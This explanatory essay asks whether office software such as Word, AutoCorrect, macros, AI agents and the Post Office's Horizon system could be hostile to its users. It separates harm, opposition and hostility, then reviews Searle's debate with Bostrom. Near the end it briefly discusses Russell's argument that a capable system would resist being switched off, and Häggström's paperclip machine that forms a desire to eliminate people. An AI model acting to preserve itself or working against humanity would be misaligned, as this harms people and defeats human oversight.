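# Could a word processor turn against its user?

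## The fear and the software it concerns

Office software means the programs used for everyday clerical work: word processors, spreadsheets, mail, slides and accounts. Users sometimes talk as if these programs had turned on them, saying that the word processor hates them or that the spreadsheet picked the day of the deadline to crash. They are mostly joking, and the joke is older than the software. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* recounts that Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made fun of the fear of out-of-control machines in a 1951 radio broadcast, following Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*. The joke raises a question that can be answered: could an office program come to wish its user ill and act on that wish?

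The complaint usually starts with a real problem. In the autumn of 2024, some Microsoft Word users edited a document, went to close the program, and clicked to save when prompted, and Word deleted the file. According to Microsoft (2024), the fault affected version 2409 and occurred when the file's name contained a "#" or an extension in capital letters, such as .DOCX. The company had finished rolling out a fix by 8 October. Users could often recover the file from the recycle bin, though not if it was on a network drive or USB stick without one, as heise online's *Microsoft warns of Word error* pointed out. A program that offers to save a file and then deletes it can seem spiteful to the user. A milder version happens every day when someone types a word, the program changes it, the person changes it back, and the program changes it again.

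The fear that such moments prompt runs four claims together.

- (a) The program may harm its user, where harm is any setback to a person's interests, whatever caused it.
- (b) The program may serve someone else against the user.
- (c) The program may pursue a goal that conflicts with the user's.
- (d) The program may come to wish the user ill and decide to act on it.

Claim (d) is the literal fear, made famous by HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Evidence for the other claims doesn't settle this one, though people often offer it as if it did. A record of the loss and of what triggered it is enough to show harm, and both exist for the 2024 fault. An investigator who wants to show that a program serves someone else has to find out whose instructions it carries out and who benefits when it does.

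Testing for a conflicting goal is different. The program has to steer toward an outcome the user does not want, trying a second route when the first is blocked. The Word fault clearly fails this test. In Heise online's attempts to reproduce the error, files vanished only when someone closed Word with the "X" in the corner and saved from the box that then appeared. Heise's advice was to save the document by hand before closing the program. If Word had the goal of destroying documents, it would have tried another way to destroy the ones saved by hand.

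Ill will further requires that something in the program represent the user and that some state of the program favour that user's loss. The words "come to" mean that this state can arise in a program that lacked it before. "Decide" means that the program compares possible actions and picks one because it leaves the user worse off. The size of the damage is irrelevant, so a bug that destroys a thesis is no more malicious than one that shifts a margin. The absence of damage would not prove good will either, since a hostile program might fail to do harm.

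### What a classic word processor does

A classic word processor, meaning one with no AI in it, spends most of its time waiting for input. Microsoft's *About Messages and Message Queues* explains that Windows programs are event-driven, which means the operating system passes them input rather than the programs fetching it themselves. When someone presses a key, the keyboard's driver turns the keypress into a message, a small packet of data, and puts it in a queue. Windows takes messages off this queue one at a time, works out which window each one is for, and posts it to the program's own queue.

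The program's main loop can be a few lines long. It takes the next message, translates the key's code into a character, passes the message to a function called the window procedure, and repeats. The window procedure reads the message's identifier, a number that marks it as an event such as a keypress, a mouse movement or a request to redraw the screen. It then runs the code that a programmer assigned to that number, which may change the document, and returns control to the system. When the queue is empty, the loop waits for another message.

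Each message contains only the window, the type of event, the time, the mouse position, and two values for details such as which key was pressed. It doesn't include who pressed the key or why. Timers can also post messages, so a word processor can act while nobody is touching the keyboard, but it handles a timer message like any other event, by running the code assigned to it.

The same mechanism explains much of what looks like a program refusing its user. If a window handles no messages for more than several seconds, Windows classes it as "not responding", hides it, and puts a ghost window of the same size in its place. The user can only move, resize or close the ghost, so someone clicking on a frozen document is clicking on a substitute for the word processor's window. In an example from Microsoft, a programmer tells a program to accept only typed characters from its queue, in a window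 that never receives keyboard input. The program hangs because it is waiting for a message that cannot come, and to the user it looks obstinate.

### How "teh" becomes "the"

AutoCorrect, the feature that repairs typing errors as they happen, arrived with Word 6.0 in 1993, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Ancient Origins Of Autocorrect*. It grew out of the glossary, an older feature that replaced an abbreviation with a longer text when the user pressed F3. *The History of Autocorrect*, an account on Languagehat, describes how Dean Hachamovitch of Microsoft first wrote code that changed "teh" to "the" when the user pressed two keys. He then realized that, because English words are separated by spaces, the space bar could trigger the correction instead. The feature feels as if it acts by itself largely because people now trigger it with a key they press all the time, rather than one they press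 on purpose to make a correction.

The patent on the feature lays out the procedure in detail. Rayson, Hachamovitch and colleagues (1998), in *Autocorrecting text typed into a word processing document*, described the version in Word 6, which works like this:

1. The user types "t", "e" and "h". After each letter Word checks whether the latest character is a delimiter, which means a space, a tab, a return or other white space. A letter is not, so the procedure stops there.
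2. The user presses the space bar. Word has kept the position at which the current word began, and it takes everything from that position up to the space as the word to examine.
3. After some checks on capital letters, Word compares "teh" with the left-hand column of a two-column list. The list that came with the program had entries for "adn", "recieve" and "teh", among others, and the user could add more. (Had there been no match, Word would have stripped off any punctuation and tried once more.) It also compares capitals: the entry "teh" catches "Teh" and "TEH" but lets "tEh" through.
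4. Word creates an undo checkpoint, so that a later Undo command can bring "teh" back. It does this before it touches the text.
5. Word replaces "teh" with the entry in the right-hand column, "the", and adjusts the capitals to match what the user typed. Then it waits for the next event.

The procedure draws only on the options that the user ticked, the two-column list, the starting position of the current word, the last 32 characters before the cursor, and a marker for whether a sentence has just ended. Ill will needs a target, and none of these can represent one. The ticked options come closest to representing the user, but they record only which boxes somebody ticked. Nothing represents what the user is trying to write, whether "the" would serve them better than "teh", or Word's own future, such as what will happen to the program if an irritated customer switches to a competitor. The five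 steps run the same way whoever or whatever is typing.

Rayson and colleagues discuss a user whose list turns "tow" into "two" but who one day means to type "tow". Word makes the change. If the user backspaces over it, types "tow" again and presses the space bar, Word 6 runs step 2 again and "two" comes back every time. The procedure keeps no record of the user's objection, so it can't treat the retyping as one, and the repeated change isn't a sign that the program is insisting. Undo works. Few people would guess that retyping the word in front of the existing space also works, because no new delimiter then follows it.

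Later versions cope better. Microsoft describes a setting under which Word adds a word to a list of exceptions if the user deletes the correction and retypes the original. Collabora Office, a rival suite, adds the word when the user undoes the replacement, according to Collabora's *Adding Exceptions to the AutoCorrect List*. In both cases the program has only added a word to a list, though to the user it seems to have taken the hint. Users can also get the opposite impression, of a grudge that spreads, because all the Office programs that have the feature share one replacement list, according to Microsoft's *Remove entries from the AutoCorrect list*. An entry that someone adds in one program therefore starts changing words in another.

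The patent's second version comes closer to guessing what the user intends, because it times the keystrokes. A typist who means "the" but whose hands are slightly out of step hits "e" and "h" almost together, so a very short gap between the two suggests a slip, while a longer one suggests that the typist meant to type them in that order. The inventors call this an "intelligent decision". Unlike the table lookup, it does make the correction depend on something about the person. But the program stores only a pair of keyboard events and their times, which it compares with a threshold and clears from memory once the word is finished.

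Tracing AutoCorrect, one small feature of a very large program, does not prove that every other feature is as simple. It does show that a skeptic can ask anyone who suspects malice in a classic word processor to point to the part that represents the user. A programmer with the source code can then look for it. The 2024 deletions caused far more distress than "teh" did, yet the conditions that Microsoft and heise online reported concern how a file name is spelled and how a window is closed, and include nothing about the user.

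### Macros, language models and AI agents

David Platt, a programming teacher who wrote a column for Microsoft's developer magazine, once praised the correction of "hte" to "the" with the words "It understands; it respects". The fear also describes software as if it had a mind, and that description fits a table lookup no better when it is meant as praise. In his column *Backlash*, Platt (2017) repeated the praise but also distinguished earlier software, which ran code that its developers wrote, from newer systems, which worked out their behaviour from large sets of data in ways their makers did not directly control. Of the newer systems he wrote, "we're not quite sure what's going to come out". Three additions to the word processor bear on the four claims, and the oldest of them runs code that its developers wrote.

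A macro is a small program stored inside a document and run by the office software. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government security agency, describes macros in Microsoft's suite as commands that someone has either written in a language named Visual Basic for Applications or recorded for later replay. Macros save people a great deal of repetitive work, but they also mean that the code running in a word processor may come from whoever sent the document. The Dutch cyber security centre (NCSC) warned in *Factsheet Office macros* that criminals use them to hide malicious software in innocent-looking files. Macros therefore make it much more plausible that a word processor could serve someone other than its user, but they give no further reason to suspect the program of ill will, since a macro runs step by step like AutoCorrect.

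Chatbots and writing assistants are built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text. During training, an automatic process adjusts a vast collection of numbers until the model's continuations resemble the text it learned from. The model learns to correct typing errors this way, among many other things, without anyone writing a row that pairs "teh" with "the". This weakens the argument from inspection. With AutoCorrect, a reader can go through the list and the five steps and see that nothing in them represents the user. The numbers in a language model have no labels, and a reader can't see as directly what they represent. This is a reason to be careful about claim (d), but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

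An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes several steps toward a task without needing approval for each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as systems that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt, and act on their surroundings, for instance by creating files or handing tasks to other agents, "with little to no human oversight". The claim about conflicting goals is not far-fetched for such a system, because it can plan toward the wrong outcome and may look for another route if one is closed, which the faulty Word of 2024 did not do.

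By 2026, Microsoft's office suite contained all three. Its macros go back decades. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, lists the suite's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of a product with ready-made agents. Since April 2026, the assistant has also taken multi-step actions inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, by default for some subscribers, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026). "A word processor" therefore no longer means one kind of program. When a paragraph changes without the user asking, the cause may be a two-column list, a stranger's macro, a sentence produced by a language model or a step in an agent's plan, and the four claims may hold for some of these causes but not others.

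## Harm, opposition and hostility

Three of the four claims use the concepts of harm, opposition and hostility, which people conflate in everyday speech. Harm depends only on what happens to the person who suffers it. Opposition means pursuing a goal that conflicts with someone else's, with or without ill will. Hostility means wanting a particular target to be worse off and being disposed to act for that reason. Any of the three can therefore be present without the other two.

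### Where the three come apart

A shelf that collapses and breaks someone's wrist harms her, but it has no goal that could conflict with her plans. If she had been standing a metre to the left, it would have missed her.

A chess program opposes the person playing it. It steers toward checkmate, and when the player blocks one attack it searches for another. Losing may not harm the player, who may even have bought the program to learn by losing to it. Chess is a slightly awkward example because it is zero-sum. A position scored at +2 for White is scored at −2 for Black, so a program that raises its own score always lowers its opponent's. Someone could therefore say that the program wants its opponent to do badly, but the score measures features of the board, such as which pieces remain and how exposed each king is. The program would pick the same move against a grandmaster, a child or a copy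 of itself, and its score does not rise if losing makes the player miserable.

Hostility can also exist without harm. Suppose an old man in a hospital bed hates his former business partner and would ruin him if he could get to a telephone. He has done the partner no harm and has no plan under way, but he is hostile under the definition because he is "disposed to act". He would still be hostile if he reached the telephone and his scheme made the partner richer instead.

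Writers on AI most often use the example of an ant colony. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, calls it a canonical analogy. Ants want to build underground colonies, and people want to build suburbs, sometimes on the same ground. People have bulldozers, so they destroy the colony. The builders do not hate the ants, and most probably never notice them. The two goals conflict, so this is opposition, and the harm to the ants is total. The builders are indifferent, meaning that the ants' loss counts neither for nor against their plan.

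One way to tell indifference from hostility is to imagine that the agent gets everything else it wanted, but the harm never happens. The builders would be just as pleased with their suburb if the ants had moved out a week earlier, whereas the old man in the hospital bed would be disappointed to hear that his partner had escaped ruin. A builder who poisons the ants because they keep getting into the cement is an intermediate case. He wants them dead, but only to protect the cement, and he would be just as happy with a barrier that kept them out. That puts him much closer to the other builders than to the old man, although the ants are no better off for it.

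Torres argued that a machine can work, or cause harm, without emotions. This was a reply to Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had argued that fears of an "evil" machine project human emotions onto computers. A word processor corrects spelling without feeling anything, and a bulldozer can wreck a city after someone wedges its throttle open with a shoe. Torres's larger argument concerns a hypothetical machine so much more capable than people that they could no more stop it than ants could stop a bulldozer. That argument depends on the difference in power, but the point about emotions applies to any machine. A program can do a great deal of damage without malice, so showing that a word processor has none does not show that it is safe to use.

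### The conditions for hostility

The definition of hostility contains three conditions, and an agent has to meet all of them:

1. The agent represents a target. Something in it stands for a particular person, group or thing.
2. The agent wants that target to be worse off.
3. The agent acts for that reason, or would if it had the chance.

The last condition rules out coincidence. A clerk who loathes a colleague and wants him to suffer might misfile his expense claim by honest mistake. The colleague suffers as a result, but the misfiling would be a hostile act only if the loathing had led to it.

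A spell checker, like AutoCorrect, works from a stored list, but it underlines words missing from the list. Suppose it underlines a client's surname and offers a rude word as the nearest match, and the writer accepts it without looking. The letter goes out and the client leaves. The harm is real, but the spell checker, like AutoCorrect, fails the first condition, because it underlined the surname only for being missing from the list.

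A spam filter is a better test because it makes something closer to a judgement. In one common design, the filter learns from messages that people have already sorted into junk and wanted mail. For each word, it calculates the ratio of how common the word is in junk to how common it is in wanted mail. Suppose a novelist receives a letter telling her that she has won a literary prize, and the ratios are 12 for "winner", 4 for "claim" and 1/8 for "manuscript". The filter treats the words as independent and multiplies their ratios to get 12 × 4 × 1/8 = 6. If it started from even odds, the odds that the letter is junk are now 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86 percent. If the filter deletes messages above 80 percent, the novelist never sees the letter and the prize goes to someone else.

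This filter comes closer to meeting the first condition than the spell checker does. If it learned from the novelist's own mail, its numbers depend on her and would be different for her neighbour. But it fails the second condition. When she rescues other letters from the junk folder, the filter changes its numbers so that similar letters are more likely to reach her. That adjustment makes her better off, and a program that favoured her loss would not need it. Nor does a simple filter oppose the spammers, although the people who maintain it do. If spammers start writing "w1nner", the filter does not adapt until somebody marks the new messages as junk.

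A guard dog meets the first condition. It sees and smells the intruder, follows him, and runs round to the gap in the hedge when the gate is shut, so it also opposes him. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the dog. Many dogs stop at the edge of the property once the intruder has left, and seem to want him gone rather than hurt. By the test used for the builders, such a dog gets what it wanted if he runs away unhurt. Another dog might ignore every passer-by except the man who used to beat it, and attack him months later in a street it has no reason to defend. That dog plausibly meets all three conditions, so hostility doesn't require language or an elaborate plan. It does require the ability to want things, and philosophers disagree about whether any program has that ability. If a dog attacks because its owner ordered it to, the ill will may belong entirely to the owner. Likewise,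 when someone deliberately misuses software, the ill will may be entirely theirs.

### Horizon: a fault in the accounts becomes a crime

The most serious British example of harm through office software involved Horizon, an accounting program developed by ICL Pathway, a British subsidiary of Fujitsu. The Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999, and every branch used it by early 2002. Postmasters run many of the branches under contract to the Post Office and are responsible for their branch's money. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry, found that bugs in Horizon sometimes produced losses and gains in branch accounts that were "illusory rather than real".

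Such a loss can arise when a fault records a payment twice. If a customer pays £2,000 in cash into an account at the counter, for example, the program's figure for the cash in the branch goes up by £4,000, while the till contains only £2,000 more. When the postmaster counts the money, the branch appears to be £2,000 short, although nobody has taken anything. From inside the branch, this shortfall looks the same as one caused by theft or by an assistant giving the wrong change. Some shortfalls probably did result from mistakes at the counter, as Williams acknowledged, and this made the false ones harder to pick out.

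The Post Office treated the shortfall as real. It held postmasters liable under their contracts for apparent losses, and many paid with their own money. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, it also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, while public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. According to the Inquiry, prosecutors used Horizon data to prove losses that, they argued, only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain. They left out the possibility that the program's figure was wrong.

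This reasoning is somewhat like that of a user who thinks a spreadsheet is out to get her. She starts from a loss and infers that something intended it. The Post Office also inferred intent, but blamed people instead of software, treating a fault in a program as proof of bad intent in its users.

English law made the figure harder to challenge. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, but Parliament repealed it with effect from April 2000, a few months after the first branches received Horizon. A defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence of faults, and a postmaster could see little more than her own screen and till. The people who knew about the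 faults worked for the supplier and the prosecutor. The presumption is only part of the explanation, because it no longer applies once there is contrary evidence, and such evidence existed from the beginning.

Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data. Williams was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this about the first version. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for almost the whole life of that version. The version that replaced it in 2010 had bugs with the same effect, and Williams found that a number of employees of both companies knew about them. Postmasters had started complaining almost as soon as the first version reached them.

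Some of the figures were never examined because defendants were under pressure to plead guilty. Williams thought it very likely that many defendants were charged with both theft and false accounting. A lawyer who didn't know about the bugs would have told such a client that a conviction for stealing from a post office would probably mean prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting would probably mean a suspended or community sentence. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting, or were advised to. There is no trial after a guilty plea, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove that any money was missing.

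A group of about 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, took the dispute over the software to the civil courts. In two judgments in 2019, the judge accepted their main arguments. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that the Post Office agreed to pay the group £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

### What the shortfalls did to people

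Williams estimated that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted, though many still lost their livelihoods and standing in the community. Press reports often give a lower number. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, counts more than 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015, but that figure covers only branch managers, while the Inquiry's includes other staff. According to City AM, some 236 people went to prison.

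In March 2025, in response to questions from the Inquiry, the Post Office named 13 people whose families say they took their own lives because of illusory shortfalls. Six of them were former postmasters. Williams had no medical evidence about the deaths and made no definitive finding that Horizon caused them, but he called it a real possibility and said there may have been other such deaths. The NZ Herald headline *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* states as fact something he left open. At least 59 people told the Inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it.

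In July 2025, Williams put the number of people eligible for redress at about 10,000 and expected it to rise. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that by 30 September 2026 about £1,731 million had been paid to more than 14,000 claimants, and 87 percent of the claims received had been settled. Most of the money has gone to people who claimed for shortfalls rather than convictions. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows that, of the £1,666 million paid by that date, £1,026 million came through the Horizon Shortfall Scheme and £387 million through the two schemes for people with convictions. Thousands of people who never faced a criminal trial also lost money, and sometimes a business, because of the same false figures, though the court cases drew most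 of the publicity.

### Was there any hostility in the program?

Horizon comes closer to meeting the first condition than AutoCorrect does. Each of its accounts belonged to a particular branch, so a false entry always affected a specific person. But the accounts tracked money and stock, not how the postmaster was doing, and a program cannot aim to make someone worse off if it has no information about how well off she is.

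The pattern of errors also counts against the second condition. The bugs created false gains as well as false losses, and a program trying to ruin postmasters would have little reason to credit them with money. The amounts also varied widely, with some claimants having to cover shortfalls of tens or hundreds of pounds while others lost everything they owned. This evidence is not conclusive, since a cunning enemy might add a few gains as cover. But ordinary bugs can explain both the gains and the losses, and no finding by the Inquiry requires another explanation.

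The Post Office, by contrast, did oppose the postmasters. It pursued them for money they said they did not owe and fought them in court over whether the data was reliable. Whether anyone there also wished them ill is a separate question. Williams described "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by both companies, but the law bars him from deciding criminal or civil liability, and he has left the detailed evidence about who knew what to a later volume. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry intends to publish all its remaining volumes together, after the people it criticises have had a chance to respond. An organisation that cared more about defending its figures than about checking them could have done all of this without malice.

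Some branches used Capture, an earlier program than Horizon, between 1992 and 2000. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, the risk advisers Kroll found in 2024 that Capture was also likely to have been faulty, and postmasters who may have suffered shortfalls because of it have their own redress scheme. If both programs led to the same kind of accusation, the way the Post Office handled shortfalls is a more promising explanation than anything peculiar to either program.

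A spreadsheet can do similar damage without a prosecutor. Excel's older file format, .xls, holds at most 65,536 rows per sheet. Suppose a health office uses a script to copy 70,000 positive test results into such a sheet, one per row, so that staff can call the patients, and the script drops any rows that don't fit. The last 4,464 patients get no call, only because they were at the end of the list. If each patient takes up four rows instead of one, the sheet is full after 16,384 patients, and more than 53,000 get no call.

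### Why the distinction matters to the people harmed

Someone who has lost a business and a good name to a false shortfall may reasonably say that none of this matters. She is bankrupt whether or not the program hated her, and "it was only a bug" can sound like an excuse. She is right that compensation should depend on what she lost, not on the program's motives. The Inquiry similarly recommends that claimants receive what a civil court would award them, at the top end of the appropriate range.

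The victims of Horizon cared where the blame lay. The group that went to court spent years and most of its settlement arguing about the cause of the shortfalls. One postmaster, describing a breakdown and several suicide attempts, told the Inquiry about "the treatment the Post Office subjected me to". Martin Griffiths, one of the 13 people named by the Post Office, died in 2013 after being falsely accused of stealing £100,000 from his branch. According to the NZ Herald, his daughter wrote that she "solely" blamed the Post Office. Witnesses at an inquiry about the Post Office would be expected to talk about it, but these two also had good reason to hate the software, and they described what people had done with it.

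What should happen next also depends on the cause. If a bug caused the harm, someone has to fix it. In the spreadsheet example, a newer file format with room for about a million rows would fix the problem, and so would a check that the number of results going in matches the number coming out. A bug can be fixed only if somebody admits it exists. The Post Office replaced the first version of Horizon in 2010 while still insisting that the system's data was reliable, and the false shortfalls continued.

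Liability falls on people and organisations. Rowe reports that police are concentrating on 15 suspects from a pool of more than 50 people of interest, and have interviewed 12 of the 15 under caution. There is also a restorative justice programme. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes it as bringing those who caused harm together with those affected to discuss the impact and work on making amends. An accounting program cannot take part in such a meeting, and blaming it would have benefited anyone at the Post Office or Fujitsu who wanted to avoid being held accountable.

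An adversary has to be restrained, because it will look for a way around any single repair. A company that catches an employee sabotaging its accounts corrects the entries he changed, but it also takes away his password, checks what else he touched and watches for another attempt. Those precautions would not have helped with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, because it had no intentions. The postmasters needed someone to check the software's figures before accusing them of theft.

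## Whether a program can have a hostile motive

AutoCorrect and Horizon fail the conditions for hostility partly because they have no information about how well their users are doing. A more elaborate program might have that information. The Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that this would make no difference, because no program has motives of any kind. His 2014 essay in the New York Review of Books, "What Your Computer Can't Know", discussed *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. If Searle was right, no word processor can be hostile to its user, whatever its code does.

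### Searle's four claims

Searle's case against Bostrom comes down to four claims:

1. Computation exists only relative to an observer.
2. A program therefore has no intelligence or motivation of its own.
3. Malice has to be real to count as malice.
4. Without consciousness, malice cannot be real.

He concluded that people need not fear superintelligent computers rising up by themselves.

The claim about observers depends on a distinction that Searle had used for decades. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains it as the difference between things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains and molecules, and things that exist only because of people's attitudes, such as money and marriage. Quillette (2025) quotes his example of a five-dollar bill, which would be just paper without the human institution of money. Searle put the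 computing that machines do in the same class as money. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he compared a person who adds 2 and 2 with a pocket calculator. He held that the person's adding is a fact about her, while the calculator only goes through electrical changes that amount to addition because somebody reads them that way.

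The same reasoning applies to AutoCorrect. A computer stores letters as numbers, and in the usual code "teh" is 116, 101, 104 while "the" is 116, 104, 101. Correcting the word means swapping the last two numbers. On Searle's view, the electrical change would happen whether or not anyone observed it, but it is a spelling correction only for people who interpret the numbers as English letters.

Searle had long used a thought experiment from 1980 to argue that programs lack minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, he imagined himself alone in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His replies convince the people outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker, though he understands nothing. Running a program can therefore make something appear to understand when it doesn't. *Can Computers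 Think?* gives his reason, which is that a program is defined only by the form of its symbols, whereas a thought or a wish has content, meaning that it is about something. A wish that a colleague will fail, for example, is about the colleague. If shuffling symbols can't supply content, a program can't wish its user well or ill.

Searle argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess because it was conscious of nothing. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the passage. Kasparov, Searle wrote, had to be conscious that he was playing chess and of much else, such as a knight threatening his queen. By the same standard, a program that ruined somebody's work would not be malicious.

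People can hate without being conscious of it, for instance while asleep. Searle's position allows for this, because in a 1995 book that New Savanna also quotes, he ruled out unconscious rule-following only where it is "inaccessible in principle to consciousness". A sleeping man's hatred can be real because he can wake up and feel it, whereas a calculator has no consciousness in which to feel hatred.

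Searle left open the possibility of a malicious machine. He allowed that people might one day build an artificial brain, perhaps out of different materials, just as they have built artificial hearts without muscle tissue. Such a brain would have to reproduce whatever in real brains causes consciousness, and a computer model of a brain would not do so, any more than a computer model of a heart pumps blood. He also found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but the malice would be the programmer's.

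### Danger without malice

Most of the replies accept, at least for the sake of argument, that computers feel nothing, but argue, as Torres did in answer to Shermer, that a machine can do harm without feelings. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, thought that behaviour matters more than inner processes, contrary to Searle. Computers that drive cars can hurt people whether or not they are conscious, which is why Google put so much work into making its self-driving cars safe.

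In an earlier paper on superintelligent machines, the philosopher David Chalmers also set aside worries about consciousness by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. He argued that a system with the outputs of a superintelligence will transform the world whether or not it is conscious, in a passage quoted by a commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion started by Forumite (2022). This does not refute Searle's account of the mind, but it removes the need to settle that account before asking whether a machine is dangerous.

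MIRI gave an example of software doing great damage with no identifiable motive. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. MIRI also imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue might crush him. He would care which outcomes the program brings about and how good it is at doing so, and it would not matter to him whether the program was literally playing chess.

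The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explained how such harm could come from a machine that does exactly what someone asked. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of them may be something people care about. Suppose someone asks an assistant to get a report down to ten pages, and the assistant's objective depends only on the page count, not on legibility. It could meet that objective by setting the whole text in 4-point type, which would make the report hard to read even though the assistant has no hostility towards readers.

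Bostrom defined superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. He added in a footnote that it made no difference whether a machine had "true intentionality", Searle's term for a mind's ability to have thoughts about things. According to MIRI, Searle did not mention either passage.

These replies succeed against Searle's conclusion that there is no danger, because he inferred it from the absence of malice without showing that it follows. They do much less to weaken his claims about malice, which some of his critics accept. Hibbard's position is therefore the better one on practical risks such as losing a thesis, but the replies so far give no reason to think Searle was wrong about whether a word processor hates its user.

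A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) used biology to reach a view like Searle's. The contributor wrote that living things care what happens to them because evolution shaped them to survive, while a computer cares about nothing and so lacks "the capacity for malice". Computers are therefore not dangerous, on this view, in the way that "snakes and hired killers" are. But a hired killer may feel nothing about the victim. Russell also thought that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running without caring about survival, because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off.

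### From a spelling checker to every program

The commenter "rgb", who quoted Chalmers, also complained that Searle compared a laptop's spelling checker with human thought and inferred from the difference that no computer could ever have psychological states. In the extracts that other critics quote at length, the examples are a pocket calculator and Deep Blue. Whichever example Searle used, the inference would be weak if it went from one simple program to all programs, just as we can't conclude that dogs are incapable of hatred because sponges are.

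Searle thought that all computation in machines depends on an observer, however complicated the machine. He was not generalising from his examples. Preston, who goes on to criticise this argument, summarises it as follows: computing consists of operations on symbols such as 0 and 1, and being a 0 is not a physical property like mass, so somebody has to assign it. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023) supports the idea with a program in which, if the computer can think of a number at all, it must be thinking of every number within a range at once, although the user interface shows only one.

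Wiedermann describes the opposing view, which he calls classical, that a device computes if it has certain physical features, whether or not anyone is observing it. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had attacked, objected to dividing things into those that depend on observers and those that do not. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the creature eating it, yet sand is never food. Searle replied that the information in books, computers and temperature gauges still derives from conscious minds.

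The dispute may matter less than either side supposed. A circuit might need someone's interpretation to be an adding machine, even if a man can be a danger to his neighbour without anyone's interpretation. But Searle agreed that the electrical changes in a machine are real and independent of observers. A missile that follows a moving heat source does so whether or not anyone describes its circuits as computing. This steering is a physical fact, and it is enough for opposition. Anyone who wants to deny that a machine can also be hostile needs a different reason, and the only one left on Searle's list is that machines aren't conscious.

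That reason is hard to assess because nobody knows how brains produce consciousness. Chalmers thought that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would also have the important aspects of a mind. Others suppose that consciousness arises once information processing becomes complex enough. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, doubted this because a mouse can feel fear and his laptop, which processes a great deal of information, could not. He considered computers no more likely to rebel than tables and chairs. His example is a good reason not to equate consciousness with computing power, but it does not show whether some other arrangement of circuits would do what the mouse's brain does. Searle conceded that people don't know how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential.

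### Desires with a "z" in front

The mathematician Häggström found the Chinese room unconvincing, but in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* he granted it for the sake of argument and tried to show that Searle's conclusion about robots still does not follow.

Häggström observed that the Chinese room is an argument about inner experience, not outward behaviour. Searle had accepted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour a human brain produces. If Searle is right, such a duplicate of a particular woman would have no real beliefs or desires. But it must contain structures that do the same job, since it behaves as she does. Häggström called these z-beliefs and z-desires, with the "z" standing for "zombie", the philosophers' word for a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The woman can form a new desire,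 such as to see Manchester United win the league or to wipe out humanity, so her duplicate can form the matching z-desire. Searle would have to accept this or retract his claim about outward behaviour.

Häggström turned to chess programs for readers who find brain duplicates too fanciful. Such a program tunes how it scores positions by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that win. It may end up giving high scores to positions with a certain pawn structure and both rooks on the c-file, a column of the board. It then tends to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. It has formed a z-desire, and it moves the rooks just as it would if the desire were real.

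Häggström then applied this to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine works out that people will try to stop it and forms the z-desire to get rid of them. He asked why, if a chess program can acquire a z-desire about rooks unsupervised, this machine couldn't acquire one about humanity. The lack of consciousness would be no obstacle. This does not show that such a machine is likely, and a plan against a whole species is considerably different from a preference for one column of a chessboard.

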